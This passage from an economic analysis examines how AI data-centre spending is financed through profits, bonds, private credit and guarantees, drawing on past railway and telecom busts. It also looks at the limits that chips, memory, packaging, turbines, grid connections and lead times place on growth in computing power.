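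AI revenue may not grow fast enough. The same authors calculate that if it tripled every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years, so tripling has to stop well before then. Technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely even double it in a year. Much of the recent surge came from one product, coding agents, whose growth may slow as ChatGPT's did. Four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time".

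The slowdown since August fits this case, but there are other explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's weak third quarter on a run of models that customers disliked, a strong competing model from OpenAI and possibly the summer season. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again, and it did in October. But if customers were only moving between labs, OpenAI should have gained what Anthropic lost. It did in the third quarter, but then its run rate stopped rising.

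How long revenue keeps tripling each year matters a great deal for infrastructure. You and Bye sketch how growth might slow as the industry matures, from 3× a year to 2×, then 1.5×, then 1.2–1.3×. If revenue is $200 billion in 2026 and the last stage is 1.25×, that path gives $600 billion in 2027 and about $2.25 trillion in 2030. If the tripling has already ended and the path starts at 2×, revenue is $400 billion in 2027 and about $940 billion in 2030.

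At Anthropic's ratio of compute to revenue, 55 cents of each dollar of revenue would go towards the data centres. The faster path would then supply about $1.2 trillion in 2030, enough to pay for capex that stayed at its 2027 level but not for capex that kept growing 44 percent a year. The slower path would supply about $520 billion, roughly half of what flat capex requires, and advertising or other uses of the chips would have to earn the rest. The latest pace of 2.4× a year lies between the two. On these numbers, with one more very good year, AI revenue could support infrastructure spending of about $1 trillion a year. Several such years in a row would be needed for that spending to keep growing at its 2024 to 2026 rates until the end of the decade.

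## Where the money comes from, and what happens if lenders pull back

AI companies pay for chips and buildings long before customers pay to use them. Until recently the hyperscalers could cover these costs from their own profits. Capex at the five largest rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, Van Nieuwerburgh finds, and will probably pass $800 billion in 2026. For the first time, that would exceed the cash their businesses generate.

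### From profits to borrowing

Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capex. In the quarter to September 2026, Amazon brought in $42.4 billion in cash from its operations and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment (Moltzen, 2026, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*). Its free cash flow was about −$35 billion, and Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion. Both companies can still report profits because they spread the cost of a chip over several years in their accounts but have to pay suppliers much sooner.

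The simplest way to fill the gap is to sell bonds. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) lists 2026 debt sales of about $99 billion by Amazon, $80 billion by Alphabet, and $25 billion each by Meta and Oracle, for a total of about $229 billion. In 2025, Morgan Stanley projected that corporate debt would supply only about $200 billion for the whole buildout from 2025 to 2028 (cited in Van Nieuwerburgh).

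Companies can also rent a data centre from a developer, who borrows to build it. Often the borrower is a special-purpose company, which owns only that project and has to repay lenders only from what the project can pay. Much of the money comes from private credit, investment funds that lend directly instead of buying bonds on a public market. Morgan Stanley expected private credit to supply $800 billion by 2028, four times as much as corporate debt would.

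Young labs rely more on selling shares, because a company owes its shareholders no fixed repayments. Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and has $131 billion in hand, according to Mowshowitz. But selling shares is least useful in a downturn, because a lab then has to give up more of the company for each dollar it raises.

### Who bears the risk at Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana combines several of these methods. It will have about 2 gigawatts of capacity and cost around $30 billion. At Van Nieuwerburgh's unit costs, buildings and power supply on that scale would cost $26 billion and computing equipment another $56 billion, so the $30 billion probably doesn't include the chips.

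Meta sold 80 percent of the project to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, a special-purpose company called Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, so debt covers about 90 percent of the cost. The equivalent figure on Meta's own balance sheet was 25 percent.

Meta will rent the campus from 2029 under five successive four-year leases, and can leave when any of them ends. That suits Meta, which doesn't know how much computing it will need in 2037, but it is a problem for lenders whose bonds run until 2049. Meta therefore guaranteed that the campus would keep a minimum value for its first 16 years of operation, as MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?* explains. If Meta left when the guaranteed value was $20 billion and the campus sold for $12 billion, Meta would pay the $8 billion difference. According to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop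 Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), this guarantee started a bidding war among lenders.

The investment blogger findvalue23, in *Study*, describes further protections, which leave Meta with most of the risk:

| If this happens | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Construction runs late | Meta pays full rent and gets credits back gradually |
| Costs run more than 5 percent over budget | Meta pays the excess |
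| Meta leaves and the campus sells for too little | Meta makes up the guaranteed value |
| Meta itself cannot pay | The joint venture's owners lose first, then the lenders |

If demand for AI fails, Meta will have to keep paying rent or honour its guarantee, but accounting rules let it leave both obligations off its balance sheet for now. Beignet's bonds yield 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly, and Van Nieuwerburgh puts the extra interest at more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds. In return, Meta protects its credit rating and its stock market valuation, which is more like a software company's than an infrastructure builder's.

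### How a lab's promise becomes a loan

OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not support borrowing on this scale alone. They usually get around this by renting from hyperscalers, which can borrow cheaply. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces a more direct route that Anthropic used:

1. Anthropic promised to rent more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, for five years.
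2. A special-purpose company used that promise to obtain $34.5 billion in loan commitments.
3. The company is buying the chips in about 16 batches and renting them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the lenders.
4. Broadcom, which profits when Google deploys more TPUs, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion of the debt that Broadcom guarantees, but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, partly because lenders of that portion are repaid last. Separate companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres for the chips, and Google guaranteed part of the rent.

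Anthropic's annualized revenue was less than $9 billion when it announced this programme. Epoch AI therefore concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. This conclusion is convincing for 2026 and 2027, but the guarantees are hard to scale up. The same lenders and Broadcom hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. If Broadcom guaranteed as much per gigawatt as in the first deal, its guarantees would total up to $600 billion, which lenders are unlikely to accept from a single chip company.

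Anthropic's compute commitments have also grown and now total roughly $800 billion, Mowshowitz reports, about six times its cash. Paying that evenly over ten years would take $80 billion a year, roughly its entire annualized revenue in October 2026. To keep compute at 55 percent of revenue, it would need about $145 billion a year in revenue.

A cloud company that holds such a contract has good reason to borrow, sign leases and order chips of its own. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have together promised more than $3 trillion of future spending, $1.3 trillion of it on leases and $1.9 trillion on other purchases, according to an October Bloomberg count reported by IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. In July it was about $900 billion, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion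 in spending commitments for AI*.

These commitments are not equivalent to $3 trillion of debt. Some payments are decades away, and a promise to pay $5 billion a year for 20 years is worth only about $57 billion today at 6 percent interest. Some commitments are unrelated to data centres, such as Amazon's payments for films and other content. Adding Anthropic's $800 billion to the total could also count the same chips twice, because a cloud company may have promised to buy the chips that Anthropic has promised to rent.

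### How much the hyperscalers can borrow

Brill, who manages bond portfolios at the investment firm Invesco, expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. Brill also expects their earnings before interest, tax and depreciation to grow 30 percent a year. If capex is $1,090 billion in 2027, as estimated earlier, free cash flow of −$200 billion implies operating cash flow of about $890 billion. The table shows how much the companies would have to raise from outside if operating cash flow also grew 30 percent a year.

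| Cash shortfall, $ billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex grows 1.2× a year | 200 | 150 | 70 | none |
| Capex grows 1.44× a year | 200 | 410 | 760 | 1,300 |
| Capex doubles every year | 200 | 1,020 | 2,860 | 6,760 |

All American companies together sold $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, a shortfall of $1.3 trillion would equal nearly half of a year's bond sales. So AI companies can borrow to cover a few years of overspending, but they can't rely on borrowing to keep increasing capex much faster than their cash flow grows.

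The forecast of 30 percent growth may also be too high, since it depends on the AI revenue that this spending is meant to produce. If cash flow grew only 15 percent a year, even 1.2× capex growth would leave a shortfall of about $390 billion in 2029.

Credit rating agencies expect spending growth to slow. S&P forecasts that the five hyperscalers and SpaceX will spend more than $7 trillion on AI-related capex from 2025 to 2030 (Jones 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). Given what the five have spent so far and the estimate for 2027, that implies growth of only about 20 percent a year from 2028. Moody's expects [capex above $1 trillion in 2027](#) from the five and CoreWeave, and expects them to rely more on debt.

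 The agency also sees more risk for the banks and private credit funds that lend to them, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元* (2026).

### Ratings, tenants and interest rates

Lenders can stop a weaker company's growth well before they reach the limit for the sector. In July 2026, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. Many insurers and bond funds can buy little or no debt rated below that. Oracle now plans to rely more on supplier finance and customer prepayments, and expects its free cash flow to turn positive by 2028. The debt of CoreWeave and similar firms fell to stressed prices in the autumn. Brill reports that lenders to other projects now want faster repayment, stronger leases and finished buildings instead of construction sites.

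Even a sound borrower can run out of lenders, because banks and insurers limit their exposure to any one company. Most of these projects depend on a few tenants, so a fund that lends to five data centres may be exposed to Meta in all five. The largest US banks already have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, utilities and related borrowers, according to Federal Reserve figures in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Borrowing for advanced computing made up about 31 percent of investment-grade debt sales by non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

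AI also competes with other investment for savings. A country's investment has to equal its own saving plus the capital it receives from abroad. If AI investment rises by 1 percent of GDP, Americans must save more, foreigners must send more capital, or other investment must fall. Foreign capital covers part of the increase almost automatically, because the Taiwanese maker of an imported server receives dollars that it or its bank can invest in American assets. Higher interest rates cause much of the remaining adjustment. Economists call the resulting fall in other investment crowding out.

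Higher rates would probably reduce other investment more than AI investment, because chips lose value so fast that interest is a small part of their cost. If investors everywhere required a return two percentage points higher, then on the assumptions used earlier, the yearly cost of owning ordinary capital would rise from 12 to 14 percent of its value, and that of AI capital from 40 to 42 percent. The formula for the best capital stock then gives a fall of about 21 percent for ordinary capital and only 7 percent for AI capital. Buildings financed with 90 percent debt are much more exposed to higher rates than chips are.

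There is little sign so far that AI borrowing is crowding out other borrowers in the bond market. Total US corporate bond sales rose by 30 percent in the first eight months of 2026, and investment-grade companies still borrow at rates less than 0.8 percentage points above the US government's. The government's borrowing costs have risen markedly (樊, 2026, *美联储重磅报告*), but AI is only one of several possible reasons.

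### How earlier booms ended

British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, but the network grew from about 2,400 miles to more than 6,000 because companies finished lines they had already started. Promoters abandoned roughly a third of the mileage that Parliament had approved at the height of the boom.

The American railway bust of 1873 slowed construction more abruptly. The bank Jay Cooke & Company failed that September, after it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railroad. Builders laid about 7,400 miles of track in 1871 but only about 1,700 in 1875. Construction of the Northern Pacific stopped at Bismarck, in what is now North Dakota, for about six years. Yet by 1882 the industry was laying more than 11,000 miles a year.

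American telecom companies cut their capital spending by roughly half between 2000 and 2003. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 with $107 billion of assets, and the investors who rescued Global Crossing, owner of a worldwide fibre network, paid $250 million for 61.5 percent of it. By some estimates less than 5 percent of the long-distance fibre in the United States was in use, and prices on the busiest routes fell by around 90 percent. Equipment makers such as Lucent, which had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing, lost both sales and loans when those customers failed. Chip companies that guarantee their customers' debts today face the same risk.

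The hyperscalers are much stronger than the telecom companies were, because advertising, shopping and older cloud services would keep earning money if AI disappointed. 樊 reports that the Federal Reserve's review makes a similar point, but adds that these cash flows kept borrowing down only until this year.

### What would stop first

A reversal would probably start with neoclouds and independent developers, because they have to keep borrowing to grow. Projects without a tenant would stop next. Hyperscalers would then cut orders they had not yet signed and let leases lapse, moving work into buildings they own, as Van Nieuwerburgh warns. Existing contracts would keep total spending up for a while, although suppliers often have to renegotiate when a customer can't pay.

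If lenders pulled back, developers would still finish many half-built data centres, but some would stand empty. A developer that has spent $10 billion of the $13 billion needed for the buildings and power supply of a one-gigawatt campus will usually find the last $3 billion, since it can't recover the $10 billion by stopping. But the computing equipment goes in last, and a tenant with spare chips elsewhere has no reason to buy more. Chip purchases could therefore fall much faster than construction.

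Chips already installed would keep running. A new data centre's running costs are less than a tenth of what it has to earn in its first year, so rents could fall by about 90 percent, as bandwidth prices did, before the owner would save money by switching it off.

Cheap computing could help research for a time. If a lab's research budget halved and the price of renting computing power fell by 60 percent, the lab could use 25 percent more of it than before. Universities and small developers would gain most because they have signed few long-term contracts. Anthropic would gain less because it would still owe the agreed price on much of its $800 billion in commitments.

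The cheap computing would not last as long as the cheap fibre did after the telecom bust, because chips wear out sooner, while fibre laid in 1999 still works. If a quarter of the chips wore out each year and nobody bought more, only 42 percent would remain after three years. Customers would also want some of the computing for inference. Research might therefore get two or three good years before the fall in investment slowed it.

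### Whether governments would step in

Governments already help pay for the buildout. Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in 2025, and China's government finances chip makers through state funds. The US government also supported the earlier buildout of the railways, giving them about 130 million acres of land.

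If private investment in AI infrastructure fell from $1.1 trillion to $600 billion a year, a government would have to spend about 1.5 percent of US GDP annually to make up the difference, roughly half of what the country spends on defence. Taking over all the research spending of the five leading labs would cost less than a quarter as much, and the government could run the research on computers that private investors had already paid for.

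A financial rescue would be easier to justify politically if banks and insurers were in danger, but it wouldn't necessarily restart construction. The US government rescued its banks in 2008, but builders started only about 550,000 homes in 2009, down from more than 2 million in 2005. Loan guarantees would do more for new data centres and cost little at first. Taxpayers would owe money only if demand failed, as Meta would at Hyperion.

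## Chips, power and construction time

A lab with $50 billion to spend on computing still needs somebody to make the chips, build the data centre and supply the electricity. If suppliers can't deliver more for a few years, extra money mostly changes who gets their output and how much they charge for it.

A data centre also needs all of its parts at once. Suppose that in one year there were enough processors for 12 million AI chips, enough memory for 10 million and enough electricity for 11 million, but suppliers could assemble only 9 million. The industry would get 9 million working chips. More power stations would not raise that number, and increasing assembly capacity to 12 million would add only one million chips, because there would be enough memory for only 10 million.

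People disagree about whether chips, power or construction time limits growth the most. A Stanford course page on AI computing names electricity, but its growth rates are only illustrative. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, told investors in January 2026 that the big cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that its own output was the main bottleneck, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By October it had sent staff to check construction and power at American data centres, and the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reports that they found no serious problem. TSMC is not neutral, but it has good reason to get this right because it would lose a lot of money if it built factories for chips that ended up in warehouses.

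### Chip factories and their equipment

TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, up from an earlier plan of $52–56 billion, and has nearly 20 factories under construction. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called the gap between demand and supply "so big" in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The business newspaper Yicai reports that in October Wei could not say whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests. TSMC's estimate of the equipment it needed for 2026 rose to 1.5 times the original figure within a quarter and to 1.9 times by July, according to 东方财富网's *台积电：同时盖20座晶圆厂也不够应付AI需求* (2026).

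The wait for more chips depends on how TSMC adds capacity. Converting existing lines is quickest, and TSMC is already moving tools from an older process to its 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI estimates that adding machines to an existing factory takes about two years, because ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, needs 12 to 18 months to deliver them. A new factory takes two to three years to build, or four to five with permits and preparation, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. A new generation of chip technology takes five to seven years from development to mass production.

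Most of the extra output in 2027 and 2028 will therefore come from decisions TSMC has already made. It expects new 3-nanometre factories to start production in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027, and in Taiwan and Japan in 2028. A lab that raises money today can't bring those dates forward by much.

TSMC is also wary of building too much. Wei told analysts that each customer's forecast is honest but the total is inaccurate, presumably because several customers expect to win the same business. Analysts polled by Bloomberg expect TSMC to invest about $75 billion in 2027, roughly 21 percent more than in 2026, while the estimates used earlier have hyperscaler capex growing twice as fast. Goldman Sachs and UBS expect TSMC to invest more, $85 billion and $90 billion respectively.

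Chipmakers can shift factory space from other products to AI for a while. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21 percent. But even if high-performance computing displaced everything else TSMC makes, revenue from it would rise by less than half at current prices.

### Memory and packaging

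AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor so data reaches it quickly. Epoch AI found that memory made up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 52 percent at the start of 2024. SK Hynix, one of only three large producers, has ordered $8 billion of machines from ASML. The technology blogger Alderson expects the machines to take a couple of years to add any output.

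Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. It was only 15 percent of component cost at the end of 2025, yet in July Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a rival packaging method because it would let TSMC sell more processors. Packaging therefore looks like the main bottleneck in mid-2026, with memory and the processors themselves close behind. This may not last, because packaging lines are usually quicker to build than chip factories.

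### Electricity, permits and workers

Many new data centres will run on natural gas, and three companies make most of the large turbines. By August 2026 GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 116 gigawatts, Siemens Energy for 69 and Mitsubishi for 35, according to Jaffe (2026). The total of 220 gigawatts, which covers every kind of customer worldwide, is only a fifth larger than the 183 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh projects American data centres alone will add by 2032.

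The queue for GE Vernova's gas turbines has grown quickly. In January the company was sold out through 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026). By the summer it was offering delivery in 2031. It plans to produce 20 gigawatts a year from the third quarter of 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). If output rises steadily between those targets, GE Vernova will need until about the end of 2030 to clear the present queue of 116 gigawatts. More than half of that queue is reservations rather than firm orders, so some delivery slots could open up sooner.

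S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy also calls the turbine market "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained". Still, a data centre can avoid needing a large new turbine by using spare grid capacity, smaller engines, or solar panels and batteries. Developers will pay well for any of these, because running costs, including electricity, are a small part of what a data centre has to earn. Doubling the price of power would cost the owner far less than leaving a finished campus idle for a year.

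Getting a grid connection can take longer than construction. American power plants that opened in 2022 and 2023 typically did so nearly five years after first applying for a connection, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Federal environmental reviews averaged about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, but many private projects don't need one, and Epoch AI expects the reviews to matter less in the current political climate.

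Local opposition is harder to predict. The newsletter FutureParty describes growing resistance from communities worried about electricity bills and water. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Developers can often move a blocked project, but they then need a new site and grid connection.

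The supply of skilled workers is the least well measured of these limits. In 2023, TSMC delayed its first Arizona factory by about a year because it could not find enough people to install the equipment. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, as long as it takes to build a new chip factory. Higher wages can attract electricians from other building sites much sooner, but this sets back the projects they leave.

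| | Situation in 2026 | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | Nearly 20 TSMC factories under construction, demand still unmet | 2 years in an existing factory, 4–5 for a new one |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest component cost of an AI chip | About 2 years for new machines |
| Packaging | Limits sales by TSMC's customers | Usually less than for a chip factory |
| Large gas turbines | 220 GW ordered or reserved | New GE Vernova orders arrive in 2031 |
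| Grid connections | Long queues for new power plants | About 5 years in recent US cases |
| Data-centre buildings | Some late deliveries | 1–3 years |
| Skilled workers | No good overall figure | 4–5 years to train an electrician |

### When more money buys higher prices

Suppose chip makers can deliver 10 million AI chips next year, no matter how much buyers offer. If buyers spend $450 billion on them instead of $300 billion, the average price rises from $30,000 to $45,000. AI investment is then half again as large, as is its share of GDP if GDP is unchanged, but the buyers get no more computing power. The extra $150 billion goes to the suppliers.

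In practice suppliers can usually squeeze out a little more when prices rise. Economists measure this by the elasticity of supply, *e*, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1 percent. Spending is price times quantity, so if demand grows while technology stays the same:

> share of log spending growth that buys more computing = *e* ÷ (1 + *e*)

| Elasticity of supply | Price when spending doubles | Computing when spending doubles |
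|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00× | 1.00× |
| 0.5 | 1.59× | 1.26× |
| 2 | 1.26× | 1.59× |

The elasticity is probably close to zero over a few months, but it could be well above 2 over five years because suppliers have time to build. A sudden surge in spending therefore buys much less computing than a steady rise that suppliers can anticipate.

Scarcity can raise memory prices sharply. TSMC's Wei told analysts he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin. At that margin, memory that costs $14 to make sells for $100. At TSMC's own margin of 67.7 percent, it would sell for about $43. The four leading AI chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the increase to high-bandwidth memory. Some of that $20 billion paid for more memory rather than higher prices, since Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes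 and the older H200 only 141.

TSMC has chosen to ration its output instead of raising prices sharply. Wei said that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price rise, and in June he promised shareholders stable prices, as Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time...’*. Stable prices at TSMC don't make computing cheap for the final user, because companies further along the supply chain can charge more for the scarce chips. FutureParty reported in April that rental prices for Nvidia's Blackwell chips had nearly doubled. Anthropic paid a premium for about half of its third-quarter compute. It had already told subscribers in the spring that they would reach their usage limits faster at busy times, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while demand for its coding assistant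 rose sharply.

TSMC says that higher component prices are hurting sales of consumer electronics and other price-sensitive products. AI companies can therefore take a larger share of the world's chips even if factories don't make many more.

Shortages could get worse if demand keeps growing at its present pace. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models grows 3.4× a year, while the number of tokens processed (the pieces of text that models read and write) grows about 10×. At those rates, demand nearly triples relative to supply each year, so even a tenfold surplus would disappear in about two years. There may have been a surplus at the end of 2025, when the world was processing 5 billion tokens a second by a rough estimate. Nvidia's newest chips alone could have produced up to 20 billion a second from a large open model if requests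 were short, but only about 500 million if they were long, as is typical of AI agents. The comparison is loose, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their models are, and higher prices would push many users to smaller ones.

Scarcity makes capex a less reliable guide to computing power. If the hyperscalers spend 44 percent more in 2027, as Wachter and Wachter estimate, but shortages alone raise the price of everything they buy by 20 percent, they will get only 20 percent more equipment and buildings of the same quality.

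### The lead-time argument

In 2025 Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, argued that these delays would slow the growth of computing power even if investors had plenty of money. Elon Musk's company xAI needed nearly $10 billion of hardware for the second phase of its Colossus data centre. A cluster a thousand times larger would cost about $10 trillion, and nobody knows whether it would be profitable. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

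Investors facing that much uncertainty can fund a tenfold increase first, see what the new models earn, and then decide whether to fund another. If the first increase fails, they will have lost a small fraction of what the full expansion would have cost.

Each increase in computing power takes longer than the one before. A lab can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but once its orders exceed what existing data centres and factories can supply, it has to wait for new ones to be built.

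| Lab's investment in computing | What the lab has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of purchased chips | About half a year |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years |
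| About $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

From these cases, Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. They put OpenAI's computing at a little over $15 billion in 2025, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, reaching a trillion-dollar cluster, 67 times as much, would take 5.3 years, until around 2030. They expect it around 2035 instead because lead times grow with scale.

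A simplified timeline gives a similar date. It assumes that $150 billion of computing has a lead time of three and a half years, that $1 trillion has one of five years, and that investors want to see half a year of results in between.

| Date | Computing in use | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $15 billion | Investors pay for an expansion to $150 billion |
| End of 2028 | $150 billion | Investors wait to see what it earns |
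| Mid-2029 | $150 billion | Investors pay for an expansion to $1 trillion |
| Mid-2034 | $1 trillion | – |

Growth averages about 1.8× a year over the first four years and less than 1.5× over the next five. Most of the delay comes from doing the steps one after another. If Edelman and Ho had only added a year to the trend for every tenfold increase, the trillion-dollar cluster would have arrived in 2032 or 2033. They are also inconsistent about the size of the effect. They usually give a year per tenfold increase, but in one place they imply eight months, and they allow that the true figure could be four.

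The argument applies more to a lab's total compute than to any single training run. Edelman and Ho thought labs could keep increasing training compute 5× a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the total.

xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size would normally take up to two years. A determined company can therefore save a lot of time on a data centre. But xAI started with an empty factory building and bought chips that Nvidia could already make, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast anyone can build a chip factory.

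A more serious objection is that construction phases can overlap. Large campuses open one building at a time, and developers can apply for permits before they have raised the money. If the investors in the timeline committed to the second expansion in mid-2027, when the first new buildings opened, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in 2032 instead of 2034. Suppliers can also start early. TSMC began building many of its new factories before any particular lab had promised to use them.

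Investors may not wait for results at all. Better tests of a model's economic value could let them predict what a larger model would earn before it is built, or a government could pay for everything up front. Edelman and Ho thought such shortcuts would reduce the slowdown but not prevent it.

### The forecast so far

The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×, faster than the 2.2× trend that Edelman and Ho expected lead times to slow. Hyperscaler spending did not slow either. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion that Epoch AI had projected in February.

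This result would hold even if Anthropic paid 30 percent more for each unit of computing, because a fourfold increase in spending would still buy about 3.1 times as much computing, well above 2.2. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4× growth in worldwide capacity also shows no slowdown, but it is based on chips sold up to the end of 2025, so it couldn't show a slowdown in 2026.

The forecast was wrong mainly about investors, who have not waited for one stage to finish before paying for the next, as Anthropic's roughly $800 billion of compute commitments and the hyperscalers' $3 trillion of spending promises show. Revenue helped, because labs could see within weeks whether customers wanted more computing. Lead times have been about as long as Edelman and Ho expected, and longer for turbines.

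OpenAI and Anthropic have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI expected this to continue in 2026. Their share can't keep growing for long. If the five leading labs had 40 percent of the world's AI computing power and tripled it every year while the world total doubled, they would need all of it in about 2.3 years.

Lead times will constrain labs more as their spending grows. A lab that spends $40–50 billion a year can mostly rely on factories and power plants that others have already started. The longest lead times in Edelman and Ho's table apply at around $300 billion. OpenAI would pass that level in 2028 if its yearly compute spending kept tripling and reached $450 billion. By then the new 3-nanometre factories should be running, but a turbine ordered this summer would still be three years away.

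## How fast computing power grows once spending levels off

If AI becomes a mature industry, with revenue that grows with the economy and companies that spend a stable share of it on research, research spending will grow as fast as GDP, by perhaps 5 percent a year, or 3 percent after inflation. Computing power for research can grow faster than that only if each dollar buys more of it or if labs draw on one-time reserves.

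### What a mature AI industry would spend on research

Large established companies already increase their research spending at roughly this pace. The 2,000 companies with the largest research budgets worldwide spent 6.3 percent more in 2024 than in 2023, according to the European Commission.

The best comparisons for AI are software, drugs and chips. The broad sectors that contain them did 60 percent of American business research in 2021, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. American chip companies spend a little under a fifth of their sales on research, their trade association reports. Drug companies spent about a quarter of their net revenue on it in 2019, the Congressional Budget Office found, and Microsoft now spends about 12 percent. These rates are high compared with the average of 3.4 percent of sales that the largest American companies doing research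 spent on it in 2015, according to the National Science Foundation (2017).

Frontier labs spend far more. Anthropic spent 60 percent of its revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, nearly as much as its annualized revenue at the end of the year.

If research spending fell to 20 percent of revenue, its growth would slow well before revenue growth did. The five leading labs will spend roughly $110 billion on research in 2026, about 55 percent of the industry's $200 billion in revenue. On the slower of the two revenue paths sketched earlier, revenue grows 47 percent a year and reaches $940 billion in 2030. A fifth of that is $188 billion, so research spending would grow only 14 percent a year. On the faster path, where revenue reaches $2.25 trillion, research spending would grow 42 percent a year.

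Research intensity might not settle at 20 percent, or settle at all. Drug companies nearly doubled theirs between 2000 and 2019, so their research spending grew almost 4 percent a year faster than their revenue. Some AI research also doesn't depend on AI revenue. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the shared costs in Alphabet's accounts, which are mainly for AI research, rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is only about 4 percent of Alphabet's revenue, so advertising revenue could pay for several times as much.

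### Nesov's calculation

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, works out how flat spending would affect the largest training systems. A training system here means all the chips a developer can use together to train one model.

| Year | Training system | Computing power (2022 = 1) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, used for GPT-4 | 1 | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips | 14 | $4–5 billion |
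| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas | about 160 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | about 2,000 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | – | $770 billion |

A 160-fold gain in four years is growth of 3.55× a year. Nesov attributes it to costs that grew 2.35× a year and price-performance that improved 1.42× a year. Those two rates multiply to only 3.3× because they cover 2024 to 2026, and growth was faster between 2022 and 2024, at about 3.7× a year.

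Nesov considered a $140 billion system in 2028 "borderline plausible" and thought a $770 billion system in 2030 probably impossible unless AI had become far more capable by then. The second figure is about equal to the five hyperscalers' total forecast investment for 2026.

If the cost of a training system stops rising, its computing power grows only with price-performance, which Nesov puts at 1.4× a year after inflation. Growth that used to take one year then takes almost four. The computing power of training systems would grow about 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold gain would take another 22 years, until 2050. If spending instead rises with the economy, at 3 percent a year after inflation, computing power grows 1.44× a year and the second 2,000-fold gain still takes about 21 years.

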